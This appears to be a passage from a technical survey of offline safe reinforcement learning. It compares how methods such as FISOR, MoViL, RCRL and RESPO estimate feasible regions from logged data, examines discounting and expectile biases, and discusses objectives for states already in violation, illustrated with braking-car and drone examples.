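The limit is counted in steps, so the time it covers depends on how often the controller acts. The car at 30 m and 20 m/s crashes two seconds later. With a step of 0.1 s, the crash is 20 steps away and the value is clearly positive, but with a step of 5 ms it is 400 steps away and the same state counts as feasible even though the crash is unavoidable. At ordinary step lengths, this error rarely matters for robots that can stop or turn within a second or two. It does matter for hazards that build up slowly, such as an electric car running out of charge after passing the last charger it could reach.

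### Signed distance or binary labels

Where the geometry is known, a designer can use a signed distance instead. In the toy problem with two hazards, Zheng and colleagues set $h$ to the hazard's radius minus the distance to the nearer hazard's center. This formula is positive inside a hazard, although their appendix describes the sign the wrong way round. A signed distance gives feasible states a margin and measures how bad a violation is. Binary labels treat hitting the wall at 10 m/s and at 20 m/s as equal, which is a drawback once a crash is certain.

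However, a signed distance can make the discounting error worse. Suppose the car from the earlier example acts every 0.1 s, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the simulator lets it pass through the wall. Under full braking $h$ rises until the car stops, so the maximum in the operator always selects the future term, and the discounted value reduces to a weighted average of $h$ along the way:

$$V_h(s_0) = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\gamma^t\, h(s_t).$$

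The early steps, when the car is still far from the wall, lower this average. At 20 m/s the average is about 5 m below the true value, which moves the boundary of the estimated region from 40 m to 35 m. A car at 36 m then counts as feasible, although it will hit the wall at more than 6 m/s even under full braking. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the shift is about half a meter. Binary labels with $M = 25$ avoid this error here, because any unavoidable crash at this speed is at most 40 steps away and the discounted value is still above 16.

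The result is worse if the simulator stops the car immediately at the wall. Then $h$ hardly rises above 0 at impact, and the average is negative in every earlier state, so all of those states count as feasible.

The exact feasible region depends only on the sign of $h$, so a designer can keep the distance for safe states and assign a large positive constant to violations. This preserves a margin on the safe side and prevents averaging from hiding a shallow violation.

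### Random transitions

If transitions are random, the worst $h$ along a trajectory is random too. An algorithm that fits $Q_h$ by squared error learns the average over possible next states, and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such an average when it writes Fisac and colleagues' operator. This average can be negative even when some outcomes are unsafe.

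With binary labels, it is possible to work out exactly what the average means. Let $K$ be the number of steps until the first violation, with $\gamma^K = 0$ if there is none. The same derivation as before gives

$$V_h(s) = (M+1)\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}[\gamma^K] - 1.$$

The expectation is the probability of violation, with later violations weighted less. A state counts as feasible when this discounted probability is at most $1/(M+1)$, which is 3.8% for $M = 25$ and 50% for $M = 1$. In a noisy system, $M$ therefore sets the risk tolerance as well as serving as a label, but it is usually chosen without considering that tolerance.

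The formula also makes FISOR's benchmark version closer to a cost critic than the definitions suggest. It is equivalent to a critic that assigns a cost of 1 to the first violation, ignores later ones and accepts states with values up to 0.038. Zheng and colleagues tried a cutoff of 0.001 for the cost critic in their toy problem. Some of FISOR's advantage over the cost critic on the benchmark may therefore come from the looser cutoff and from ignoring repeated violations, rather than from scoring the worst moment.

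Another option is to learn the probability of violation directly. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe RESPO, which Ganai, Gong and colleagues published in 2023, as a method of this kind for stochastic systems. Let $P(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever violating the constraint that any policy can achieve from $s$. Then

$$P(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } h(s) > 0, \qquad P(s) = \min_a \mathbb{E}[P(s')] \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

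The strictly feasible states are those with $P(s) = 0$. A probability is easy to interpret, so a designer can justify a limit such as 1% more easily than a choice of $M$. But this recursion is also undiscounted, and $P = 1$ everywhere is one of its solutions. Testing for exactly zero also has the same problem as a cost budget of zero.

Persistent noise can also make the whole state space count as infeasible. For the drone with a 0.1% chance per step of being blown over a boundary, $P = 1$ in every state. Discounting at 0.99 lowers $P$ to about 0.09, which is still above the threshold of 0.038 for $M = 25$. A probability over a fixed number of steps is more useful for such a system.

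Control theory more often handles noise by assuming that the disturbance always takes the most harmful value within given bounds, so the recursion takes a maximum over disturbances instead of an average over outcomes. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies this form to offline data and proves that the recursion's discounted version is a contraction. In the exact, undiscounted form, a value of at most 0 again guarantees safety, provided that the real disturbances stay within the bounds. The designer has to supply those bounds, because a log contains only the disturbances that occurred.

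### Operators that keep the exact region

*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a discounted formulation with a unique solution. According to Solanki and colleagues, it recovers the exact region only as discounting vanishes. For deterministic systems, newer operators remove this discounting error and are still contractions.

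El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, apply the discount only to the future term. They present the operator for reaching a target and note that avoidance works the same way. For avoidance, and in the sign convention used here, it is

$$V(s) = \max\{h(s),\ \gamma \min_a V(s')\}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad V(s) = \min_\pi \max_t \gamma^t h(s_t).$$

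An update reduces the difference between any two candidate functions to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so the operator is a contraction. Multiplying $h$ by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so an unavoidable violation gives a positive value however far away it is. For the car at 36 m, using signed distance, this operator gives about +2.7, while Fisac and colleagues' operator gives about −1.0.

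The drawback is that feasible states lose their margin. If $h$ stays negative forever, $\gamma^t h(s_t)$ approaches 0, so every feasible state has a value of exactly 0 over an unlimited horizon. Every infeasible state has a positive value, but it may be tiny. Wang and Zhang make the related point that fitting errors can change the sign of the small values that arise over long horizons.

In practice, a designer needs a cutoff slightly above 0, which again limits the horizon. With binary labels, a violation $k$ steps away has the value $25\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cutoff of 0.1 misses violations 550 or more steps away, and a cutoff of 1 misses those 321 or more steps away, close to the older operator's limit of 325 steps. The new operator therefore gains little with binary labels. It is much more useful with a signed distance, because the older operator then mixes the margins of the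 early steps into the result, and changing the cutoff cannot undo this.

Solanki and colleagues obtain an exact region differently, using the discounted sum of a running cost that is zero outside the target set and nonzero inside it. Because this is an ordinary discounted sum, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can learn it, and the paper proves both the contraction and the exactness of the region. If the target is the unsafe set and the controller tries to avoid it, the method amounts to using the cost value $V_c$ with a budget of zero. The theorem confirms that a zero budget describes the feasible region exactly, but it doesn't help a network distinguish zero from almost zero.

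### A test against a known region

El-Hajj and colleagues tested their operator on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and must avoid a circular obstacle. The zero boundary they learned closely matched the one from a conventional solver. They trained with a known model of the car instead of logged data, and they leave open whether training with a neural network converges in general.

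Wang and Zhang repeated the test with a similar car and added two methods that learned from 200,000 logged transitions, FISOR and their own method, MoViL. MoViL avoids discounting by working with sets. It starts from $\mathcal{K}_0$, the states that are safe now, and repeatedly removes those from which no action leads back into the set:

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1} = \{s \in \mathcal{K}_k : \text{some action leads to } s' \in \mathcal{K}_k\}.$$

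$\mathcal{K}_k$ contains the states from which the system can stay safe for $k$ more steps. Under mild continuity conditions, these sets shrink to exactly the feasible region as $k$ increases. The network learns a yes-or-no label in each round, so its training target does not decay as the horizon grows.

| Method | Infeasible states accepted | Feasible states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
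| MoViL | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| El-Hajj and colleagues' operator, with a known model | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 min |

FISOR's errors are all on the cautious side. Discounting can only cause errors in the other direction, so FISOR's caution more likely comes from the way it approximates the minimum over logged actions, where a few values near 25 can outweigh many near −1. The test could hardly have revealed a discounting error, though, because MoViL's accuracy leveled off after about ten rounds, which suggests that almost every unavoidable crash was within ten steps, far short of 325.

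MoViL also has a limited horizon. Wang and Zhang ran at most 100 rounds on the DSRL tasks, so the recursion itself can't rule out a state whose unavoidable violation is 150 steps away. This horizon is shorter than FISOR's in theory, although the number of rounds is easier to interpret than a combination of $\gamma$ and $M$. For any of these methods, the designer should estimate how many control steps can pass between a violation becoming unavoidable and occurring, then set the discount factor or the number of rounds to cover them.

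## Estimating the feasible region from logged transitions

The discounted operator uses $\min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')$, the safety value of the best action in the next state. A minimum over unlogged actions tends to select the network's most optimistic estimates, so a state from which a crash is certain can count as feasible. The next update passes the error on to every state that leads to that state.

One remedy is to take the minimum only over actions in the support of the behavior policy. Zheng and colleagues note that doing this directly requires a model of that policy, which would have its own errors. Another remedy is to average over the logged actions, which requires no such model. However, Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) point out in *V-OCBF* that the average describes how safe the behavior policy was, and that the resulting safe set is overly conservative.

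### Reversed expectile regression

FISOR uses a compromise between the average and the minimum. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, developed it for rewards, where the aim is a maximum, and Zheng and colleagues reversed it. One network learns $V_h$ and another learns $Q_h$, each with its own loss. The loss for $V_h$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)|\;u^2\,\Big], \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s),$$

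where the expectation runs over logged states and actions, and $\mathbb{1}(u>0)$ is 1 if $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary squared error, and $V_h(s)$ becomes the average of $Q_h$ over the logged actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, FISOR's setting, an action safer than the current estimate gets a weight of 0.9 and a more dangerous one gets 0.1. The safer actions therefore pull $V_h$ down nine times as hard as the others pull it up. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V_h$ approaches the lowest $Q_h$ among actions in the support.

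The loss for $Q_h$ is plain squared error against the discounted target, with $V_h(s')$ in place of the minimum:

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\big(Q_h(s,a) - y_h\big)^2\Big], \qquad y_h = \gamma\,\max\{V_h(s'),\ h(s)\} + (1-\gamma)\,h(s).$$

Training alternates between the two losses. Neither evaluates $Q_h$ at an action outside the log.

A separate $V_h$ is needed when transitions are random. Without it, the asymmetric weights would apply directly to the targets. Kostrikov and colleagues explain that a good target may then come from a lucky outcome rather than a good action. Mistaking one for the other would be a serious safety error. Suppose the only logged action in a state causes a violation 20% of the time. With FISOR's labels of −1 and 25, asymmetric weights on the targets give a value of about −0.3, so the state counts as feasible. Plain squared error gives the action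 a $Q_h$ of about 4.1, so the state counts as infeasible.

The method can also combine parts of different trajectories, which Kostrikov and colleagues call stitching. Suppose one driver brakes hard from 50 m, releases the brake at 20 m and crashes. Another starts at 20 m, at the same speed the first driver had there, and stops in time. No logged trajectory stops safely from 50 m, but the value of the successful stop passes back through the shared state, so the method can classify the state at 50 m as feasible.

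However, stitching can't supply an action that nobody took. In the earlier example where no driver braked harder than 3 m/s², even a perfect fit leaves the boundary at 67 m. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that their value never exceeds that of the best supported action. By the same argument in reverse, the exact solution for $V_h$ never falls below the discounted value of the safest supported action. So any optimism in the learned region that isn't due to discounting comes from network error or limited data.

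In a continuous state space, a log rarely contains the same state twice, so the "logged actions at a state" are actions taken at nearby states that the network treats as similar. The method needs these nearby states to compare actions, but using them blurs the boundary of the feasible region because some of them lie on the other side of it.

### Twin critics

Even for a logged action, a low value may be a network error, and asymmetric weighting favors low values. Suppose all the logged actions at a state are equally dangerous, and the errors in $Q_h$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Then $V_h$ is 0.86 too low at $\tau = 0.9$ and 1.72 too low at $\tau = 0.99$. A state with a true value of 1.5 therefore counts as infeasible at $\tau = 0.9$ but feasible at $\tau = 0.99$.

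FISOR and the method of Keswani and colleagues both train two $Q_h$ networks from different random starting points and use the larger of the two values when fitting $V_h$. If the two networks' errors are independent, this reduces the shortfall from 0.86 to about 0.14 at $\tau = 0.9$, and from 1.72 to about 0.8 at $\tau = 0.99$. The real benefit is probably smaller, because both networks learn from the same transitions, so their errors are likely correlated.

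### The bias of the expectile

At any $\tau$ below 1, dangerous actions keep some weight, and FISOR's labels make that weight count for a lot. Suppose a state is safe now, a fraction $p$ of its logged actions lead to a violation on the next step, and the rest lead to permanent safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the violating actions have $Q_h = -0.01 + 0.99 \times 25 = 24.74$ and the safe ones have $Q_h = -1$. *GEM* (2026), a paper on choosing actions in offline learning, writes out the condition that defines an expectile: the weighted errors above and below it must cancel. Here that means

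$$(1-\tau)\,p\,(24.74 - V_h) = \tau\,(1-p)\,(V_h + 1).$$

Setting $V_h = 0$ gives the fraction of violating actions at which the state starts to count as infeasible:

$$p^* = \frac{\tau}{\tau + 24.74\,(1-\tau)}.$$

For $\tau = 0.9$, this threshold is about 27%. If 30% of the drivers in a log missed a bend and the rest took it safely, the estimate marks the approach to the bend as infeasible. With $\tau = 0.99$, the threshold rises to 80%. A plain average would mark the state infeasible at 4%, so FISOR's setting is much better than averaging but still far from a minimum.

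The size of the violation label $M$ pulls in two directions. A larger $M$ postpones the discounting error, but it also gives each dangerous action more influence on $V_h$. For $\gamma = 0.99$:

| $M$ | Steps at which an unavoidable violation starts to count as feasible | Violating share that makes a state infeasible, $\tau = 0.9$ | Same, $\tau = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 90% | 99% |
| 25 | 325 | 27% | 80% |
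| 100 | 460 | 8% | 50% |
| 1000 | 688 | 0.9% | 9% |

Raising $M$ from 25 to 1000 roughly doubles the horizon but cuts the tolerated share of violating actions by a factor of about 30. Zheng and colleagues used $M = 25$ for all their main benchmark tasks but $M = 1$ when they trained FISOR to imitate high-reward driving trajectories, so this bias differs greatly between the two settings.

The 27% figure also assumes that the danger occurs at only one state. On a narrow mountain road, a small share of the logged steering actions might go over the edge at every step, while the rest lead to an identical state. Each state's value then includes the discounted risk of all the later ones. Solving the two equations for a constant $V_h$ gives a threshold of only 0.36% at $\tau = 0.9$ and 3.8% at $\tau = 0.99$. If the drivers went over the edge once in 200 steps, FISOR's settings would mark the whole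 road as infeasible, even though every state on it has a safe action. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999, which a longer road might seem to require, lowers the threshold at $\tau = 0.9$ further, to 0.04%.

A higher $\tau$ reduces the bias but, as the twin-critic figures show, makes the estimate more sensitive to network error. Zheng and colleagues varied $\tau$ on their toy problem with two hazards and found that the learned region shrank as $\tau$ fell. They consider this acceptable because a smaller region is less likely to include infeasible states. This preference is reasonable for a hard constraint, although a region that is too small can also reduce safety.

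*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* applies the same pair of losses to recordings of a real vehicle in extreme maneuvers, but weights each sample by $1/(|V_h(s)| + \epsilon)$ so that states near the estimated boundary count most. This weight is the same for every action at a given state, so it doesn't correct the expectile's bias. Because the weight depends on the estimate, a state that the network wrongly places far from the boundary gets little weight, and the mistake is harder to correct.

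The same paper defines its safety value with the worst possible disturbance, but its training target uses the next state recorded in the log. The learned value therefore averages over the logged disturbances, and the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Monotone Viability Learning

Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, avoids the trade-off over $M$ by learning the shrinking sets $\mathcal{K}_k$ introduced earlier, where $\mathcal{K}_k$ contains the states from which the system can stay safe for $k$ more steps.

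The exact recursion removes a state when no action leads back into the set. A log can't show that, only how often the logged actions led back. MoViL therefore estimates a probability. For the set $\widehat{\mathcal{K}}_{k-1}$ from the previous round, each logged transition gets the target

$$Y_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the transition has no violation and } s' \in \widehat{\mathcal{K}}_{k-1}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

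If transitions are deterministic, the average of $Y_k$ at a state $s$ is the share $p_k(s)$ of the behavior policy's actions that lead safely back into the set. A state stays in the set if $p_k(s)$ is at least $p_{\min}$, which Wang and Zhang set to 0.1.

On the same scale, FISOR with its usual settings needs about 73% of the logged actions to be safe when the others violate the constraint immediately. MoViL needs only 10%, and its tolerance for unsafe actions doesn't shrink over a long stretch of risky states. On the mountain road, 99.5% of actions lead to another acceptable state, so every state passes in every round.

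**Calibration.** The network that estimates $p_k$ is a classifier trained with asymmetric weights, $\tau$ for positive targets and $1-\tau$ for negative ones. With $\tau = 0.995$, the positive examples count 199 times as much, which makes the network attend to rare safe actions but also inflates its output. If the true share is $p$, the ideal output is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)},$$

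so a share of 10% produces an output of 0.96. MoViL reverses this inflation with a formula, then corrects the remaining error with a single offset, which it fits on trajectories held out from training. After calibration, $p_{\min}$ means the same thing whatever the value of $\tau$. FISOR has no equivalent step, so the share of unsafe actions that it tolerates depends on $\tau$, $M$ and $\gamma$ together.

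Once MoViL removes a state from the feasible set, the state never returns. If the network removes a good state by mistake, the states that lead to it lose a safe successor, and the next round may remove them too. Wrongly keeping a state is less of a problem because later rounds can still remove it. To guard against wrongful removals, MoViL keeps a logged state in the set in round $k$ if at least $k$ steps without a violation followed it in the log, whatever the network outputs. This rule is sound in a deterministic system because the trajectory proves that $k$ safe steps are possible from that state. In a noisy system, the trajectory may have avoided violations by chance, so the rule can keep a dangerous state in the set.

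The rounds stop once the share of held-out states in the set levels off, or at a fixed maximum.

### What the recovery theorem guarantees

Wang and Zhang prove that, under certain conditions, the learned sets stay inside the exact ones and still contain every state with enough support in the log. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of currently safe states. The theorem assumes that:

- transitions are deterministic, along with mild conditions on continuity and on the sets of safe states and actions;
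- from every state in $\mathcal{C}$, the behavior policy has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of choosing an action that leads safely back into $\mathcal{C}$;
- in every round and at every state still in the set, the calibrated estimate is at most $\varepsilon_-$ too low and at most $\varepsilon_+$ too high;
- the cutoff satisfies $\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \le \alpha - \varepsilon_-$.

Then $\mathcal{C} \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{K}}_k \subseteq \mathcal{K}_k$ for every $k$.

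The proof is by induction over rounds. A state in $\mathcal{C}$ has a true share of at least $\alpha$, so its estimate is at least $\alpha - \varepsilon_-$ and passes the cutoff. A state outside $\mathcal{K}_k$ has no action that leads back into the previous set, so its true share is 0. Its estimate is at most $\varepsilon_+$, which is below the cutoff, so MoViL removes it. If the estimates can be off by 0.05 in either direction and $p_{\min}$ is 0.1, the theorem covers any set with $\alpha$ of at least 0.15.

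The condition on estimation errors is the hardest to justify. It must hold at every state in the set, including those far from any data, but we can only measure errors on held-out logs at states like the logged ones. A low average error doesn't rule out a large overestimate at a single state, which can be enough to put an infeasible state in the final set.

The support condition also limits how much of the feasible region MoViL can recover. Suppose the drivers' braking is spread evenly between 0 and 5 m/s². Only a tenth of their actions are harder than 4.5 m/s², so with $p_{\min} = 0.1$, any state that requires harder braking is eventually dropped from the estimated region. At 20 m/s, this moves the boundary from 40 m to about 44 m. At the true boundary, only full braking works, and a driver almost never brakes at exactly the maximum. The theorem guarantees the exact feasible region only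 when the support condition holds all the way to the boundary, and many real logs won't meet that requirement.

### The test against a grid solution

In the steering test described earlier, Wang and Zhang's simulated Dubins car moved at a speed of 1, turned at a rate between −1 and 1, and made a decision every 0.1 time units. The obstacle had a radius of 0.8. A conventional solver computed the reference region on a grid of 91 × 91 positions and 40 headings. The comparison covered 60,000 states, half with positions drawn from the whole area and half with positions drawn from a ring around the obstacle.

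The overlap between the learned and reference regions (the number of states in both divided by the number in either) averaged 99.34% for MoViL and 94.48% for FISOR over three runs. As the earlier table showed, FISOR's errors were all rejections of feasible states, while MoViL rejected a few feasible states and accepted a few infeasible ones.

FISOR errs in the direction of the expectile's bias. Close to the obstacle, a large share of the logged steering actions lead to a collision, so FISOR rejects some states from which a sharp turn would have avoided one. Wang and Zhang used FISOR's published settings, and a higher $\tau$ might have narrowed the gap.

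MoViL recovers more of the usable region than FISOR, but its result is not obviously better for a hard constraint, because FISOR never accepted an infeasible state, the error that leads to a crash. MoViL's 0.42% rate of accepting infeasible states may also understate the risk. Some of the infeasible test states lie inside the obstacle, where any method should reject them, so the error rate among the difficult states is probably higher. A reward-seeking policy can also end up near the boundary, for example because the shortest route passes close to the obstacle, and then it visits the misclassified states more often than a random sample would.

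The log was also unusually favorable. Many trajectories started near the obstacle, and the steering was either random or at full lock, so the log included many of the maneuvers that matter at the boundary, as the theorem's support condition requires. The simulated car is also deterministic. Ordinary driving records contain few near misses and hardly any full-lock turns, and a log with no violations needs different methods.

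### Can a region be too small?

Results on the DSRL benchmark suggest that excessive caution can make a controller less safe. When Wang and Zhang removed witness protection, which should make the learned sets smaller, average cost over eight robot tasks rose and reward fell. Removing calibration also raised the cost but left reward about the same. On DroneCircle, raising $p_{\min}$ from 0.005 to 0.2 lowered the cost substantially, but a further increase to 0.3 raised it again.

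A likely reason is MoViL's run-time rule, which switches to a backup action chosen by a cost critic whenever the usual action fails a check. If the region is too small, the controller relies on that critic more often, including where the usual action was fine. This effect depends on how good the backup is, so it may not apply to every method, but it weakens the argument that a smaller region is always safer.

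### Checking a learned region

An engineer can test a region for several kinds of error before any policy runs on the real system.

The most direct way to check a learned region is to compare it with the results of a known emergency maneuver. Zheng and colleagues obtained the true region for their toy problem by simulating the strongest braking combined with the sharpest turn away from the hazard. The same comparison works on a real task if there is a simulator or a reliable formula, such as the one for a car's stopping distance. Any state from which the maneuver succeeds is feasible, so a region that excludes it is too small. A state may still be feasible if the maneuver fails, because another maneuver might have worked.

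Plotting the learned region can reveal errors that don't show up in a single accuracy figure. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) released code that includes a script for drawing the region learned in their point-robot task. For a car, an engineer could plot the boundary's distance from the wall at several speeds. That distance should grow roughly with the square of the speed, so a boundary that moves closer to the wall as the car goes faster is clearly wrong.

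Engineers can use crashes held out from training to test whether the estimated region is too optimistic, meaning that it accepts infeasible states. They work backward from each crash to find the last state that the region accepts. If a car approaches the wall at a steady 20 m/s and becomes infeasible 40 m away, two seconds before impact, then a region that still accepts the car one second before impact is too large.

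Held-out safe trajectories can show whether the estimated region is too small. In a nearly deterministic system, a state followed by several hundred safe steps is very likely feasible, so the share of such states that the region excludes is a useful estimate of how often feasible states are wrongly removed. The check is less reliable in noisy systems, for the same reason that witness protection is.

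For FISOR and similar methods, we can also compare the two networks. Keswani and colleagues treat a logged transition as inconsistent if $V_h(s) > 0$ but $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$, because a state can't be infeasible if one of its actions is safe. They exclude such transitions when training the policy. Counting them is also a good test for the expectile's bias. In the bend example, where 30% of drivers failed, the transitions of the other 70% would all be inconsistent. A cluster of these transitions in one part of the state space suggests that $\tau$ is too low or $M$ too high there.

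Finally, the engineer can retrain with different settings, for example with $\tau$ at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, or with several values of $p_{\min}$. Retraining is quick, since a million training steps of FISOR take about 45 minutes on one graphics card. States whose classification changes with the settings are worth examining by hand, starting with those the policy is likely to visit. Agreement across settings is weaker evidence than disagreement, because every version learns from the same log and may share errors where the log lacks data.

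## Setting different objectives for feasible and infeasible states

Once the feasible region is estimated, the policy needs one objective for states inside it and another for states outside it. The car at 50 m and 20 m/s can maximize reward without ever violating the constraint, but at 30 m no policy can meet that objective because every policy crashes.

Always choosing the safest action doesn't work either. For $h = -d$, the lowest safety value at 200 m comes from braking to a stop immediately, so the car would never get anywhere. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out that a policy needs its safest action only at the boundary of the feasible region. In the interior, many actions keep the system safe, and the policy can choose among them by reward.

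### The split objective

Their method, RCRL, gives the two kinds of state different objectives. Let $V_h^\pi(s)$ be the worst future value of $h$ under the policy $\pi$ itself, and let $\mathcal{S}_f$ be the largest feasible region. For starting states $s$, RCRL solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}(s \in \mathcal{S}_f) - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}(s \notin \mathcal{S}_f)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \ \text{ for } s \in \mathcal{S}_f.$$

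The policy earns as much reward as it safely can from feasible states and minimizes the worst violation from infeasible ones.

With exact values and deterministic transitions, these two aims never compete, so no weight is needed to balance reward against safety. A trajectory that starts in the feasible region stays there, so the policy's choices outside don't affect its return. A trajectory that starts outside can enter the region only after a violation, since otherwise its starting state would have been feasible. Its largest violation has therefore already occurred by the time it enters, and pursuing reward inside the region can't increase it.

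RCRL trains online and $\mathcal{S}_f$ isn't known in advance, so it can't apply this formula directly. Instead, the switch between objectives emerges during training. RCRL learns a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state and minimizes the average of $-V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)V_h^\pi(s)$. In an infeasible state, $V_h^\pi(s)$ is positive under every policy, so $\lambda(s)$ grows until it reaches a preset cap, and the safety term far outweighs the reward term.

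In one test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5, although parts of the circle lay outside that band. RCRL learned to follow the circle closely without leaving the band. A baseline built on a hand-designed barrier function also stayed inside, but only by flying horizontally.

RCRL's drawback is that the reward critic, safety critic, policy and multiplier all change together. Zheng and colleagues report that this coupling makes training severely unstable. RCRL's convergence proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that the critics learn fastest and the multiplier slowest.

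### FISOR's decoupled form

FISOR removes the coupling by learning $V_h$ and $Q_h$ from the log before it considers any policy. It also learns reward values with implicit Q-learning. The policy's problem then splits into a separate choice of actions at each state:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_h(s) \le 0: &\quad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big], \ \text{using only actions with } Q_h(s,a) \le 0,\\
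V_h(s) > 0: &\quad \min_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_h(s,a)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Here $A_r = Q_r - V_r$ is the reward advantage, which measures how much an action's estimated return exceeds the state's estimated value, and $A_h = Q_h - V_h$ is the corresponding difference for safety. In both feasible and infeasible states, the policy must also stay close to the behavior policy. The solution reweights the logged actions using a formula that depends on whether the state is feasible.

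The condition $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$ allows only actions that lead to another feasible state. If the car at 50 m acts every 0.1 s, it can coast for five steps before it reaches 40 m, and until then the condition doesn't interfere with the pursuit of reward. A sixth step of coasting would take the car to 38 m, where $V_h = +2$, so at 40 m the condition allows only full braking.

Keswani and colleagues use the same split in their method, FOCAL, but improve the policy by following a critic's gradient, the direction to change the action to raise or lower the critic's value. Each logged transition uses only one critic's gradient. They leave the safety gradient out of the feasible half because reducing $Q_h$ further would push the policy toward the middle of the feasible region and reduce its reward. FOCAL also drops transitions that take an unsafe action from a feasible state, so it uses them for neither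 imitation nor policy improvement.

### Choosing the least bad crash

With full braking, a car that starts 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at 10 m/s after two seconds. Without braking, it hits the wall at 20 m/s after 1.5 seconds, with four times the kinetic energy. The designer's definition of $h$ determines whether the infeasible objective assigns these two crashes different values.

With signed distance, full braking gives $Q_h = 10$, the number of meters the car would overshoot if it could pass through the wall. Coasting for one 0.1 s step and then braking fully gives $Q_h = 12$. Minimizing $Q_h$ therefore favors braking at once, and the 2 m difference reflects how much more severe the violation is after coasting.

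FISOR's binary labels give both crashes an exact value of 25. With discounting, a violation $k$ steps away has value $26\gamma^k - 1$, so the values of the two crashes can differ only because of when they happen. A policy that minimizes this value delays the violation as long as possible, regardless of its severity.

For the two ways of hitting the wall, this happens to give the right answer, since braking also delays the crash. It gives the wrong answer if the car could instead scrape a guardrail half a second from now at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The table compares binary labels with a graded version that labels each violation 25 plus the impact speed, using $\gamma = 0.99$ and steps of 0.1 s:

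| Course of action from 30 m | Steps until contact | Value, binary $h$ | Value, graded $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully, hit the wall at 10 m/s | 20 | 20.3 | 28.4 |
| Don't brake, hit the wall at 20 m/s | 15 | 21.4 | 38.6 |
| Scrape the guardrail at 1 m/s | 5 | 23.7 | 24.7 |

With binary labels, the policy chooses hitting the wall over scraping the guardrail because the wall impact comes later. With graded labels, it chooses the guardrail, and the gap between the two wall impacts grows from about 1 to about 10. If the log records impact speed or force, it's worth using in $h$. Keeping the constant 25 still protects against discounting error.

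### Why the value gives no reason to leave

Grading the labels doesn't help with another weakness, which appears once the system is already in violation. Suppose the current state has $h(s) > 0$, and action $a$ leads to a state from which nothing worse than $h(s)$ needs to happen, so that $V_h(s') \le h(s)$. Then the larger term in the discounted operator's maximum is $h(s)$, which leaves

$$Q_h(s,a) = \gamma\,h(s) + (1-\gamma)\,h(s) = h(s).$$

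$Q_h$ no longer depends on the next state's value, so for every $\gamma$, an action that immediately leaves the hazard gets the same $Q_h$ as one that stays there forever.

With binary labels, the problem affects every violating state. No value can exceed 25, so every action in such a state has $Q_h = 25$ and $A_h = 0$. With exact values, FISOR's policy would imitate the logged actions there, and FOCAL's safety gradient would be zero. Learned networks assign different values to these actions, but the differences come from fitting errors or the influence of neighboring states.

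Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that minimizing the worst violation, as RCRL does, doesn't ensure that the policy returns to the feasible region when it can, and permits any number of smaller violations. The worst violation is also a weak training signal, because an improvement that leaves it unchanged doesn't change the value of any state before that violation.

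Their method, RESPO, instead minimizes the discounted sum of costs in infeasible states. With a cost of 1 per violating step and $\gamma = 0.99$, this sum is 1 if the policy leaves the hazard on the next step and 100 if it stays forever, so the objective clearly favors leaving. They prove that, for deterministic systems and under some further assumptions, the optimal policy returns to the feasible region whenever some policy can, provided that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Roughly, a policy that never returns keeps adding violations, and their sum outgrows the finite cost of any route back as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

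Minimizing summed cost can also lead to the worse outcome. If the guardrail scrape lasts three seconds at a cost of 1 per step, its discounted total is about 25, while a single impact with the wall at 10 m/s, with a cost of 10, comes to about 8. A policy that minimizes the sum would therefore hit the wall. The worst violation is the better measure when the harm comes from one severe moment, and the sum is better when harm grows with time spent in violation, as for a robot driving through a contaminated area.

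The objective for infeasible states can use both summed cost and $V_h$. Zheng and colleagues first write this objective with summed cost, then replace it with $V_h$, the quantity they use to find the feasible region. They object to the cost critic mainly because it can't distinguish zero from almost zero at the region's boundary, but that distinction doesn't matter in a state already known to be infeasible. A designer could therefore find the region with $V_h$, minimize the worst violation outside it, and use summed cost to choose among actions that tie.

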